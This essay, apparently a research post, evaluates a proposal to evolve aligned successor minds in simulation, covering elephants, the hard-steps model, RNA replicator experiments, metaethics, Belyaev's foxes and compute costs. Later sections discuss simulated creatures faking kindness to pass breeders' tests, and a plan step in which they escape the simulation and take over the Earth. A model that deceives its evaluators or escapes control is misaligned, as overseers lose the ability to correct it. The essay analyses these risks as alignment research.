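That reputation has some basis. Joshua Plotnik and Frans de Waal (2014) watched 26 captive Asian elephants in Thailand and found that after something upset one elephant, others approached it, touched it with their trunks and made soft calls more often than in calm periods. Elephants also live for decades in families led by older females, so they meet both Hamilton's condition and the condition for reciprocity. They would probably pass a loose test of social behaviour and might pass much of the test of motive. We know nothing about what elephants would want after long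 reflection, because they have never had the language or intellect for it.

Kwa suggested that values might become fixed early, so developers could evolve creatures to an elephant's level of intelligence and then train them further by ordinary methods. Darwin would have expected otherwise, since he thought that memory, language and public opinion turn social instincts into a conscience. Sarma and Hay likewise treat cognition and culture as separate ingredients of human values. If they are right, an elephant's present character determines only part of what an intelligent elephant would value.

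Elephants can also be violent toward other species, and upbringing affects whether they are. In the 1990s, young male elephants in South Africa's Pilanesberg reserve killed more than 40 white rhinoceroses. Managers had moved the elephants there as orphans after culls elsewhere, and the animals had grown up without older males. Rob Slotow and colleagues reported in 2000 that the killing stopped after the reserve brought in six mature bulls. The young males may have learned to behave less violently from the older bulls, whose presence also shortened the young males' periods of musth, a state of high testosterone and aggression. Someone who chose elephants as a starting point would therefore have to reproduce a society with older males as well as the animals themselves, or the elephants might develop values like those of the Pilanesberg orphans.

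## Judging a start from the first self-replicators

A re-run of evolution from the first self-replicators would have to produce the nerves, bodies and social groups that elephants and ants already have. A commenter on Kwa's post thought it would be hard to get near human values from that start, and there are two separate reasons to agree. Intelligent creatures might never evolve, or they might evolve with motives quite unlike those of humans.

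### From a copying molecule to a creature with values

A self-copying molecule can't value anything, and life on Earth went through a long series of changes before any creature could. Some of those changes seem to have happened only once. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for the older changes, which fill the first four rows of this table.

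| Change | How often it happened | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Once among surviving life | Rival forms of life may have vanished without trace |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Once, in the ancestors of cyanobacteria | The first oxygen producers may have outcompeted later ones |
| Complex cells, with a nucleus and mitochondria | Once among surviving life | Some early fossils may come from separate, extinct attempts |
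| Complex multicellular bodies | At least five times, including animals, land plants and fungi | Only the animal kind has cells that can swallow other cells |
| Nervous systems | Once or twice | Comb jellies may have evolved theirs separately |
| Learning from reward | Found in mammals, insects and octopuses | Their common ancestor may already have had a simple form |
| Social life | Many times | It ranges from ant colonies to elephant families |
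| Language | Once, as far as anyone knows | Neanderthals may have had it too |

Changes that have happened many times will probably happen again. Image-forming eyes, for example, have evolved perhaps 40 times. A change that appears to have happened only once is harder to interpret, and Mills and colleagues offer three explanations. It may have been improbable. It may have been likely, but the first lineage to make the change then filled the available space or altered the planet so that no other lineage could repeat it. Or it may have happened several times, but the other lineages died out without leaving recognisable fossils.

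The history of photosynthesis in complex cells shows how easily evidence of a repeated evolutionary change could disappear. Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plant cells, descend from a bacterium that a complex cell took in more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* gained photosynthesis separately by taking in a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, although biologists had widely thought that this kind of change had happened only once. Researchers know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the change had happened twice.

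A re-run would begin with no established lineages, so if they were all that kept a change from happening again, it would probably happen in the re-run too. But a different lineage might undergo the change first, and its descendants would also inherit that lineage's other traits. So even if complex cells or large animals were almost certain to evolve, they might not be much like the ones on Earth.

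### How improbable intelligence might be

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is very rare, based on when humans evolved. The Sun should burn steadily for about 10 billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution needs should be so close to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolves much faster, humans should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. If it usually takes much longer, it will evolve on very few planets, but on those few it has to appear before the star burns out, and will often appear late. Carter chose the second explanation and proposed that human evolution included one or two *hard steps*, meaning essential changes that would usually take longer than the time available.

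Suppose a planet needs *n* hard steps, each of which can happen only after the one before, and that each has a small chance λ of happening per billion years. The chance of completing them all within *t* billion years is roughly

P ≈ (λ*t*)<sup>*n*</sup> / *n*!

With three steps, a λ of 0.01 and 5 billion years, P is about 0.00002, or one planet in 48,000. P grows with the *n*th power of time, so doubling the time would make success eight times as likely.

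The model also predicts when the steps should happen. On the rare planets where all of them do, their dates are like points dropped at random on a line, which on average divide it evenly. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of step number *m* as

*t*<sub>m</sub> = *m* × *t*<sub>h</sub> / (*n* + 1)

where *t*<sub>h</sub> is how long the planet remains habitable. With Carter's 10 billion years, a single step would fall at 5 billion on average, close to the date when humans appeared. But later research suggests that the Earth will be habitable for only 5 or 6 billion years in total. If the figure is 5.7 billion, the last of four steps would fall at 4 × 5.7 / 5 = 4.56 billion years, which fits humans well.

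Watson defends the model but thinks four steps are too many, because some changes took a long time to affect the planet. Bacteria began to release oxygen about half a billion years before much of it built up in the air, and large animals appeared more than a billion years after complex cells. During such delays, the next step can't happen. If the delays add up to Δ, the steps have only *t*<sub>h</sub> − Δ in which to fall, and the average date of the last one becomes

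*t*<sub>n</sub> = (*n* × *t*<sub>h</sub> + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

With delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit is two or three steps. Watson's candidates for these steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. Complex multicellular bodies don't qualify because they evolved several times.

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere did not reliably reach until 420 to 400 million years ago. The air was therefore unsuitable for humans for about 91% of Earth's history. Carter had found it hard to imagine what could have delayed human evolution so much. The slow build-up of oxygen is a plausible explanation, even if evolution could otherwise have produced humans readily.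 Mills and colleagues present their proposal as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

The known dates aren't enough to tell which account is right, since both predict that humans would appear late. Telescope observations of other planets might be. Watson expects planets with oxygen-rich air to be extremely rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, and common among long-habitable planets with life if there are no hard steps. Until such evidence is available, someone simulating evolution from the first self-replicators would not know whether to expect success in the first few runs or only after trillions.

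### Intelligence without human-like motives

Even if intelligence evolved, the re-run could fail in other ways, for example if the intelligent creatures lived alone. Octopuses solve puzzles and use tools, but most are solitary, and the mothers die around the time their eggs hatch, so the young learn nothing from their parents. An intelligent species that lived like this might have no use for promises, fairness or friendship. It would also have trouble building a civilisation, because each individual's discoveries would be lost when it died.

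Or the creatures might live together but have quite different motives from humans, like the thinking bees Darwin imagined, who would consider it a duty to kill their brothers.

The hard-steps model is about the chance that intelligence evolves, not about either of these failures. Whether intelligence evolves on one planet in ten or one in a trillion, the proportion of intelligent species that are kind could be the same. Watson says the model can describe any attribute of complex organisms, so someone could count kindness as an extra hard step. But whatever makes human kindness distinctive evolved in the last few million years, along with human intelligence. On a scale of billions of years, the two evolved at the same time, so the model can't show whether kindness needed a separate step.

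However, intelligence and social life may be linked. Mills and colleagues include prosociality, a readiness to help others, among the traits researchers often use to describe human-like intelligence. If a technological civilisation requires cooperation among many individuals, any re-run that produced one would also have produced social creatures. That would make solitary intelligence less of a worry but would not rule out creatures like the bees, which also cooperate extremely well.

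### What replicators evolve

Experiments on molecules that get copied show what selection does before there are any organisms. Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA from a virus that infects bacteria into a test tube with raw material and the enzyme that copies the RNA, then repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967, *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*). According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, after 74 transfers the RNA had lost all its genes but kept the part that the enzyme recognises.

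Reviews disagree about how short the RNA became. *Viruses and Evolution* gives 218 nucleotides, the units of RNA, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives 470 and also a different starting length. Either way, it lost more than four-fifths of its length. In nature, the virus needs its genes to build a coat and infect new bacteria, but in the tube there was nothing to infect. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* explains that shorter molecules had the advantage because the enzyme copied them faster. Selection could also add abilities. When the group put in a chemical that interferes with copying, three mutations made the RNA more resistant within 25 transfers.

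A protein enzyme copied Spiegelman's RNA, so the RNA was not a true self-replicator. Researchers have spent decades looking for an RNA molecule that can copy itself. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* describes a molecule from 2013 that could make RNA strands longer than itself but could not copy its own sequence. In 2025, *Roles of dimeric intermediates in RNA-catalyzed rolling circle synthesis* still listed sustained RNA-catalyzed self-replication as undemonstrated.

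The closest approach to a self-replicator so far is QT45, an RNA molecule of only 45 nucleotides. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, developed it from a pool of about 12 trillion random sequences. RNA is copied in two stages. A strand serves as the template for its complement, which then serves as the template for a new copy of the original. QT45 can carry out both stages, but only in separate reactions, and each yields about 0.2% after 72 days in ice. It also makes too many errors, placing only 94.1% of the nucleotides correctly when it built its complement. The team's model suggests that working molecules would make up less than 0.5% of the population at that accuracy, but about 12% at the 97.4% accuracy of a larger RNA enzyme.

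QT45 also shows how little the first replicators would determine about later values. Each position in an RNA strand holds one of four nucleotides, or two bits of information, so QT45's 45 positions hold at most 90 bits, about as much as eleven typed characters. The molecule could not specify a nerve, a parent or a companion, so everything that matters to values would have to come from later evolution.

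Gerald Joyce's laboratory got RNA to replicate indefinitely without protein enzymes, using pairs of RNA molecules that make each other by joining ready-made pieces. Scientific American reports that the replicators multiplied by a factor of 10<sup>23</sup> in 100 hours, and that new combinations soon replaced the original types. But none of the new types could do anything its ancestors could not.

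More complicated relationships can evolve if the RNA carries a gene. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) began with one RNA that carries the gene for the enzyme that copies it. They put it into tiny water droplets in oil, along with the machinery that *E. coli* uses to make proteins. After every five hours of copying, they added fresh droplets and stirred, repeating this for 240 rounds. Some strands lost the gene and became parasites, which could multiply only by using enzymes made from other strands' genes.

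By the end, the single RNA had given rise to three lineages of hosts, which made their own enzyme, and two lineages of parasites. One host's enzyme copied all five lineages, which the team describes as cooperation. Two more runs from round 76 also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites, but through different mutations. The proteins in Xie and colleagues' experiment similarly reached the same function by different routes. Because all three runs shared the first 76 rounds, they don't show how often the original molecule would lead to the same result.

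Digital replicators have evolved in similar ways. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a virtual world in which short programs competed for computer time and memory. He started it with one self-copying program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost the copying code and ran their neighbours' code instead. Hosts became resistant, and some evolved ways to capture the parasites' computer time. Some later programs could copy themselves only with help from similar neighbours, and cheats then evolved that exploited this arrangement.

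Ray wrote the first replicator himself, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed in 2024 that this isn't always necessary. They started with about 131,000 short random programs and repeatedly joined two, ran the result and separated them, so that each could overwrite part of the other. No score rewarded copying, but in about 40% of runs, self-replicating programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over. None appeared when they used another simple programming language.

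These systems suggest that some outcomes are very repeatable. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes parasites as inevitable even in the simplest replicating systems, because a replicator can always lose a function and depend on others for it. Faster copying, parasites, defences and cooperation have all evolved in molecules or programs that feel nothing, and none of these outcomes involves care, fairness or pleasure. An RNA strand whose enzyme copies its neighbours has no generous motive, so cooperation at this level is no evidence that kind creatures would eventually evolve.

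### What selection guarantees

The argument against such a distant start applies however hard it is to evolve intelligence. Wherever things copy themselves with heritable errors and compete for limited resources, selection favours those that persist and reproduce best. Any creatures alive after billions of years will have ways to obtain energy, avoid damage and reproduce, because lineages that lacked these will have died out.

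Selection alone doesn't determine how they will do these things. An oyster releases millions of eggs and never meets its offspring, while an elephant cares for one calf for years. Both are successful, but only the elephant's way of life gives a parent reason to love its young. The ancestors of oysters and elephants diverged more than 500 million years ago, and many later changes, such as milk and long childhoods, helped make elephants affectionate. A re-run from a self-replicator would pass through many such branchings. To produce human-like values, most of the important ones would have to go the same way again, or selection would have to bring lineages on different paths to similar motives.

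Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains how preferences could grow out of selection for survival. An animal that relied on natural selection to correct its mistakes would die of them, so selection favours internal stand-ins for it. Heylighen calls these *vicarious selectors*, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen traces these stand-ins back to the cell membrane, which lets food in and keeps toxins out. Bacteria go further and change direction when food becomes scarcer. More complex animals add layers to the old ones, so they can avoid a thorn bush by imagining the pain instead of feeling it.

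This account implies that creatures from any starting point would have preferences, and that their simplest preferences would often match those of humans, because everything alive has to deal with shortages and damage. Preferences that evolved later depend more on how a lineage lived, because a preference only has to correlate with reproductive success in the conditions where it evolved. For example, loving its own children helps an elephant reproduce but would not help an oyster.

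Heylighen also believes that natural selection promotes selfishness, so that at the most basic level an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring. This confuses what selection favours with what an animal wants. Affection for a companion can also help an animal survive and reproduce, and vampire bats feed unrelated companions. Selection may reliably produce competition from any starting point, but that doesn't mean the creatures will care only about themselves and their offspring.

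Heylighen contrasts evolved organisms with language models, which he thinks have no drive to dominate because people select them for being useful. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him about AI. But if Heylighen is right, Kwa's plan to evolve a successor from scratch would introduce a rivalry that ordinary training avoids.

Evolution would also continue after intelligence appeared. In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that enough further evolution will produce descendants who know that they simply want more descendants. People now have a jumble of desires that led to children in the past. Hanson expects a single abstract goal to work better when conditions keep changing, because a creature with that goal can work out new ways to achieve it. He thinks such a goal would evolve in any society where selection continues. If mobs punished people who broke their rules, selection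 would favour pleasing the mob, but only as a means of having more descendants.

Hanson thinks the only way to prevent this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would require a civilisation-wide government, and he thinks a civilisation under one might slowly decay. He accepts that maximising reproduction might also satisfy other values in some conditions, but doubts that those conditions would last.

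If Hanson is right, the starting point matters only for a time, because re-runs from apes and from RNA would eventually reach the same non-human values. Human-like values would be a passing stage in the history of an intelligent species, so anyone simulating evolution to get them would have to stop the re-run before that stage ended.

Heylighen gives a reason to doubt the prediction. He argues that no mind could calculate the best action from one overall goal in a complicated world, because the possibilities multiply faster than any computer could examine them. Organisms therefore rely on many partial substitutes for that goal. If so, selection might strengthen people's ordinary desire for children without ever replacing their other desires. Many people already understand what natural selection favours, and very few organise their lives around it, though the theory is less than two centuries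 old and selection has had little time to favour those who do.

### Convergence and repeated attempts

Apes, crows and octopuses evolved intelligence separately, but this is weak evidence that intelligence would evolve again from the first self-replicators. All three inherited complex cells from one ancestor, and probably nerves as well. A re-run would first have to produce animals, or something else that could do what animals do. Someone who shares Conway Morris's confidence in convergence would still expect intelligence and social life to evolve again from almost any starting point.

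Convergence also gives more reason to expect similar behaviour than similar motives. Returning favours can benefit even creatures descended from an unfamiliar kind of cell, but their reasons for doing it would depend on the minds they had inherited. Those minds could differ far more among re-runs of evolution from RNA than among mammals.

In the example with three hard steps, a simulator who kept restarting the run until intelligence appeared would need about 48,000 attempts on average. But discarding the runs without intelligence would not improve the values of the creatures in the remaining runs.

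Researchers might also struggle to tell which runs to keep. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) compares starting points for evolving intelligent machines, from bare rules under which replication has to emerge to ordinary machine learning. A simpler start requires fewer assumptions that might be wrong, but more computation. Hannun warns that the intelligence that emerged might not be comparable to that of animals and humans. If researchers couldn't recognise a creature's intelligence, they would find it very hard to judge whether it was kind.

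Hannun suggests choosing the starting point *S* that gives the lowest value of

*C*(*S*) + *T*(*S*)

where *C* is the complexity of the most advanced organism at that point, which someone would have to describe to a computer, and *T* is the time that evolution would then need to reach human intelligence. By his own rough estimates, the best choice is around the first large multicellular organisms. Neither term measures what the intelligent creatures would want. If motives like those of humans are more likely from a closer relative, adding a term for values would favour a later start, and therefore organisms that are harder to describe.

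### Whether reasoning could reach the same morality

The starting point might matter less if moral realists are right that some things are good or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. Intelligent creatures of any ancestry might then discover these moral truths by reasoning, as Sidgwick hoped a superior bee would, and end up agreeing with thoughtful humans.

Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, people think they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that realists have no good account of how this influence is related to the moral truths they believe in.

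If selection shaped human values without any relation to the truth about values, it would be remarkable luck if people had ended up anywhere near that truth. Street compares this to trying to sail to Bermuda while letting the wind and tides decide the course. Careful reflection might not help, because people can assess one value only by relying on others, which selection has also influenced. Creatures from another re-run would have the same problem but start from different values, so there would be little reason to expect them to reach the same values as humans.

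If human ancestors left more descendants because they recognised moral truths, selection would favour recognising the same truths in a re-run. Street thinks there is a better explanation. Parents who believed they should feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not the belief was true. We can explain why it helped to value one's children without mentioning any moral truth, whereas we can't explain why it helped to believe that a lion was nearby without mentioning the lion.

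David Enoch replied for the realists in 2010 that selection could have led people toward moral truths without their ancestors having detected any. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that promote survival, so on that assumption many of them will be roughly correct. Street objects that the assumption is itself the sort of belief in question. Even if Enoch is right, his reply offers only modest hope for a distant start. Creatures of any origin would probably agree that their own survival was good, but they could still have no concern for strangers.

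Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer gave a more ambitious reply in 2012. They argue that selection explains why people favour relatives and partners but can't easily explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because acting on that belief would usually reduce a person's reproductive success. They conclude that people reached this belief by reasoning. If so, any sufficiently rational creature could reach it too, even one whose ancestors never cared for their young.

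However, cultural history might explain the belief just as well. Guy Kahane also pointed out in 2014 that an impartial principle is not enough by itself, because people also need to know what is good for each individual. Selection has influenced their beliefs about that, including the belief that pain is bad. Intelligent descendants of an oyster-like animal might accept that everyone's good counts equally and still think that a good life consists of releasing as many eggs as possible. They would then impartially promote something that humans would not value.

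## Whether selective breeding can make up for a distant start

Reasoning alone may not bring the intelligent descendants of an oyster-like animal to value what humans value, but someone running a simulation could also breed them for the values they lacked. Kwa's proposal, *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, includes such a stage. It has five steps:

1. Find the values-important features of human evolution.
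2. Design a training procedure, such as a series of simulated environments, that keeps as many of these features as possible and drops the costly rest.
3. If alignment still looks intractable, run the procedure until the creatures approach human intelligence.
4. Modify the creatures or breed them selectively to bring their values closer to human ones.
5. Let them become superintelligent, leave the simulation and take over the Earth before anyone builds a misaligned AI.

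In the fourth step, breeders would favour creatures that cooperate with aliens, care about a wide range of beings and are cautious about building AI. Kwa suggests that in an optimistic scenario this would provide as much selection as it took to turn wolves into dogs, or "thousands of bits." Evolution would then only need to produce the beginnings of human-like values occasionally, and the breeders could develop them from there. If so, a distant start might be nearly as good as a close one.

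### How much selection is thousands of bits

Breeders apply one bit of selection when they let only the best half of a population reproduce. Keeping the best quarter is two bits, because it halves the population twice. In general, if they keep a fraction *p*,

bits per generation = log<sub>2</sub>(1 / *p*)

Suppose breeders start with 1,000 creatures, let the kindest 500 produce the next 1,000, and do this for ten generations. Keeping half the creatures is one bit of selection, so they apply ten bits in total. With ten bits in a single round, they could pick out one creature in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, if they could rank them all correctly.

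| Share of creatures that breed | Bits per generation | Generations needed for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 1,000 |
| Best tenth | 3.3 | About 300 |
| Best thousandth | 10 | About 100 |
| Best millionth | 20 | About 50 |

Kwa gives no calculation for dogs, but the figure is plausible as a total. Dogs separated from wolves at least 15,000 years ago. At three years per generation, that is 5,000 generations, and one bit per generation would total 5,000 bits. But much of this selection had nothing to do with friendliness. Some of the strongest signs of selection in dogs are in genes for digesting starch (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019, *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*).

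The larger problem is that Kwa would breed only the last few generations. Fitting 1,000 bits of selection into ten generations would take 100 bits in each, which means keeping one creature out of about 10<sup>30</sup>. A simulator could run 300 generations, since simulated creatures need not take 20 years to grow up. But a longer programme would give the creatures more time to evolve deception, which Kwa thought was probably not a huge concern if the breeding was brief and ended before they surpassed humans.

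### What selection has to work on

Bits measure how strict the breeders are, which is different from how much the creatures change. Animal breeders estimate the change with a simple equation:

*R* = *h*<sup>2</sup> × *S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, *h*<sup>2</sup> is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes, and *R* is how far the offspring exceed the old average. If the parents score 10 points above average for friendliness and *h*<sup>2</sup> is 0.35, their offspring will average 3.5 points above it. If all the creatures have the same genes, *h*<sup>2</sup> is zero and the offspring are no friendlier than before, however few parents the breeders choose.

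Breeding can still produce animals unlike any of the founders. Suppose kindness depends on 20 genes, and for each gene, half the creatures carry the version that promotes kindness. Only about one creature in a million would have all 20 versions, so a herd of 1,000 would probably contain none. By mating the kindest creatures, breeders could bring the 20 versions together over several generations. But if no creature carries any of those versions, the breeders have to wait for new mutations, which Lenski's bacteria also needed before they could use citrate.

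The starting point still matters. Apes already differ in how they treat strangers, so if evolution were re-run from apes, breeders would probably have something to select. Intelligent descendants of an animal that never met its young might have no affection for anyone, which would leave breeders with none to extend to strangers.

### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known test of how quickly selective breeding can change an animal's attitude to another species began in Novosibirsk in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to repeat the first stage of domestication with silver foxes, a colour variety of the red fox. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first 40 years of the experiment. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia, and selected only for tameness.

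An experimenter tested each pup every month, starting at one month old, by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team sorted the foxes into three classes: those that fled or bit, those that tolerated handling, and those that wagged their tails and whined for attention. The team did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that they would not learn tameness. In the early 1960s, the researchers also swapped newborns and even embryos between mothers with different temperaments. These studies suggested that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to an experimenter.

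By the sixth generation the team needed a new class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that sought people out and licked them like dogs. These were 2% of the foxes at first, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

In the later years, only 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females bred. That is about 4.5 bits of selection per generation for males and 2.3 for females, or 3.4 on average. If selection was this strict throughout, the whole programme applied between 100 and 120 bits. This is encouraging for Kwa because breeders could change a simple disposition without thousands of bits. Selection also changed more than the animals' outward behaviour. Ordinary pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but the selected pups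 did so at nine weeks or later, and their stress hormones also rose later.

But the foxes' friendliness was narrow. Pups tested together competed for the handler's attention and snarled fiercely at one another. The breeders had selected only for friendliness to humans. Breeders who wanted creatures to care about a wide range of others would have to test how they treated many kinds of others, and even then the creatures might care only about the kinds in the test.

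The foxes also had a head start. Lord and colleagues traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the late 1800s. A promoter of the trade, who was photographed in 1922 with one of his foxes in his arms, sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Maternally inherited DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes was all Canadian. Belyaev had also favoured unusually calm animals when he chose the founders. On this account, his team made an existing trait common, which would explain how the foxes changed so much in ten generations. A genetic study of the foxes, *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, also attributes the speed of the change to variation that the founders already carried.

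Trut wrote in 1999 that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. She disputes the critics' conclusions. But according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she accepts that a small share of the farm foxes, under 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive. Even by her account, the team had some calm animals to start from. Belyaev's attempt with wild river otters went much worse. Few bred successfully in captivity, and Lord and colleagues report that the experiment was discontinued.

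Belyaev also believed that selection for tameness had given the foxes floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. If so, breeding simulated creatures for cooperation might change their other values in ways nobody intended. Lord and colleagues weaken this example by showing that white patches and floppy ears already occurred in foxes on the Canadian farms. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but rejects their wider claim that scientists have overstated how often such traits occur together in domestic animals.

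### Choosing creatures by their writing

The commenter who thought a re-run of evolution from chimpanzees may well produce fairly similar values expected "very similar values" if someone then selected the results using various pieces of text. The commenter didn't explain the method, but the idea seems to be that creatures who write as humans do probably also think and feel much as humans do.

The test is far too strict if taken literally. Each character of English carries roughly one bit of information given the text before it, so a 1,000-character passage holds about 1,000 bits. Even if the creatures already wrote fluent English, a simulator who insisted on an exact match might need about 2<sup>1000</sup> re-runs to find it.

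A looser comparison would be more feasible. The simulator could translate what the creatures wrote about strangers, children or revenge, and keep the populations whose views most resembled those in human books. But someone would first have to learn an alien language well enough to tell a sincere moral essay from propaganda. Language models also write much as humans do without having human ancestors, so similar text is weak evidence of similar motives unless the creatures' history makes those motives likely anyway, which is more plausible if they evolved from apes than if they evolved from RNA.

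The same commenter doubted that Kwa could reduce the resources needed without defeating the purpose of the exercise. Kwa lists several ways to reduce them. Programmers could copy memories into newborns, leave out bodies (which weigh about 50 times as much as brains), and do without the 500 or more individuals that a real population needs to avoid inbreeding. They might also replace evolution with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors.

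The commenter listed the substitutions: gradient descent for evolution, something simpler for DNA and proteins, downloaded memories for learning, and a video game for the ancestral environment. With all of these in place, the commenter wrote, "you are basically training a neural net to do things that seem nice." The result would be an ordinary AI system, with no special reason to have human-like values. The commenter thought it sounded easier to start with the human genome and simulate its growth into a person.

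Some of the shortcuts might also remove features Kwa wants to keep. Newborns who receive adult memories don't need years of care, but shared care of slow-growing children is one of the better-supported explanations of human generosity. The programmers would have to know that childhood was unimportant before they removed it, and the first step of the plan gives them no reliable way to find out.

### What breeders could get wrong

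Breeders can see only what creatures do. Suppose one creature in ten cares about others, the rest pretend to, and offspring are always the same kind as their parents. If 90% of the caring creatures pass each generation's test but only 60% of the pretenders do, ten generations will raise the caring share from 10% to about 86%. If the pretenders also pass 90% of the time, the share stays at 10% however long the breeding continues. Foxes couldn't work out what the experimenters were looking for, but creatures close to human intelligence might.

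Someone breeding simulated creatures would have some advantages over a fox breeder. They could put a creature in a situation where kindness brought no reward, as in the dictator game, or examine its simulated brain directly. But a clever creature might suspect a test, and a complete record of its brain activity would be useful only to someone who knew which patterns corresponded to concern for others.

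If Kwa's list of features is wrong, breeders can correct only the faults they think to look for. They might test for cooperation and never notice that the creatures lacked a desire for novelty. How much a missing feature matters depends on whether other features can substitute for it, as in the arithmetic for 100 features.

Even creatures successfully bred for their values might build AI successors that don't share those values. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to happen inside the simulation, because people could warn the creatures, remove economic reasons for building AI, or stop the run. The creatures might also find it easier to improve themselves than to design a new mind. One commenter was unconvinced, because the creatures could build such an AI after leaving the simulation, and competition might favour minds without social instincts, whether the creatures built those minds from scratch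 or gradually became them.

Another comment describes a simulated world with an exit that only a superintelligence could open. Its inhabitants would have no better chance of aligning that superintelligence than humans have. People could try to help the most careful group of simulated researchers, but would first have to find it in a world whose language they didn't know.

The result also depends on who does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, argues that people with foresight can select AI systems for traits such as docility and non-aggression, so even a highly competitive market need not favour selfish ones. But it accepts that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced on their own and competed without human supervision. Kwa's plan moves from the safer condition to the more dangerous one in its fifth step, when the breeders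 lose control.

The commenter who worried about successors also thought the plan could count as a success only by a "very very low bar", and was fairly optimistic that ordinary alignment research could meet that bar without simulating evolution. This is a serious objection because Kwa recommends the plan as a fallback for a world where alignment has proved intractable, and a partial success at alignment might be just as good and require far fewer resources.

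### The cost of starting early

An early starting point requires the designer to know less about minds, but it requires more computation. Hannun divides the possible starting points into four broad options.

| Start | What the designer supplies | What has to emerge |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent evolution | Basic rules, like a simple chemistry | Replication, evolution and intelligence |
| Meta-evolutionary algorithm | Replicators and first versions of the rules for reproduction and development | Better rules, and intelligence |
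| Evolutionary algorithm | Fixed rules and a measure of success | Intelligence |
| Machine learning | A network design, a goal and a training method | Skills and knowledge |

Hannun favours the meta-evolutionary algorithm because it doesn't have to discover replication but still lets evolution improve the rest. He is concerned with intelligence, for which a wrong starting assumption is mainly an obstacle, but for values a correct one is an advantage. A simulation that began with a working ape brain would include affection and loyalty from the start, while one that began with a simple chemistry might not produce them, however much computation it used.

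More than a decade ago, Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to re-run a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year. Their range works out at a total of about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a central figure of about 10<sup>41</sup> for the same task, as the most demanding of several guesses at what advanced AI might need. Two years later she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that much simpler training might be enough. The computation needed to re-run evolution had not fallen much. By 2025 the largest AI training runs with public estimates used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, some 200 trillion times less than Cotra's figure.

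These totals cover only nervous systems, so they already reflect the computation Kwa saves by leaving out bodies. They also leave out the environment. Simulating food, weather and predators would take more computation, and a crude simulation might remove the pressures that made animals sociable.

A rough calculation shows how much a later start could save. Suppose 200,000 apes are alive at any time, and imitating each brain takes 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, about a third of a common estimate for the human brain. Six million years is about 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> seconds, so the total is

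200,000 × (3 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>34</sup> operations

That estimate is one ten-millionth of Cotra's figure, though it leaves out every other species and assumes that a single re-run of evolution is enough. It is still about 20 million times the computation used in the largest AI training runs of 2025. Kwa thought people might agree to build a successor that took three times as much computation as ordinary AI, but perhaps not one that took 1,000 times as much.

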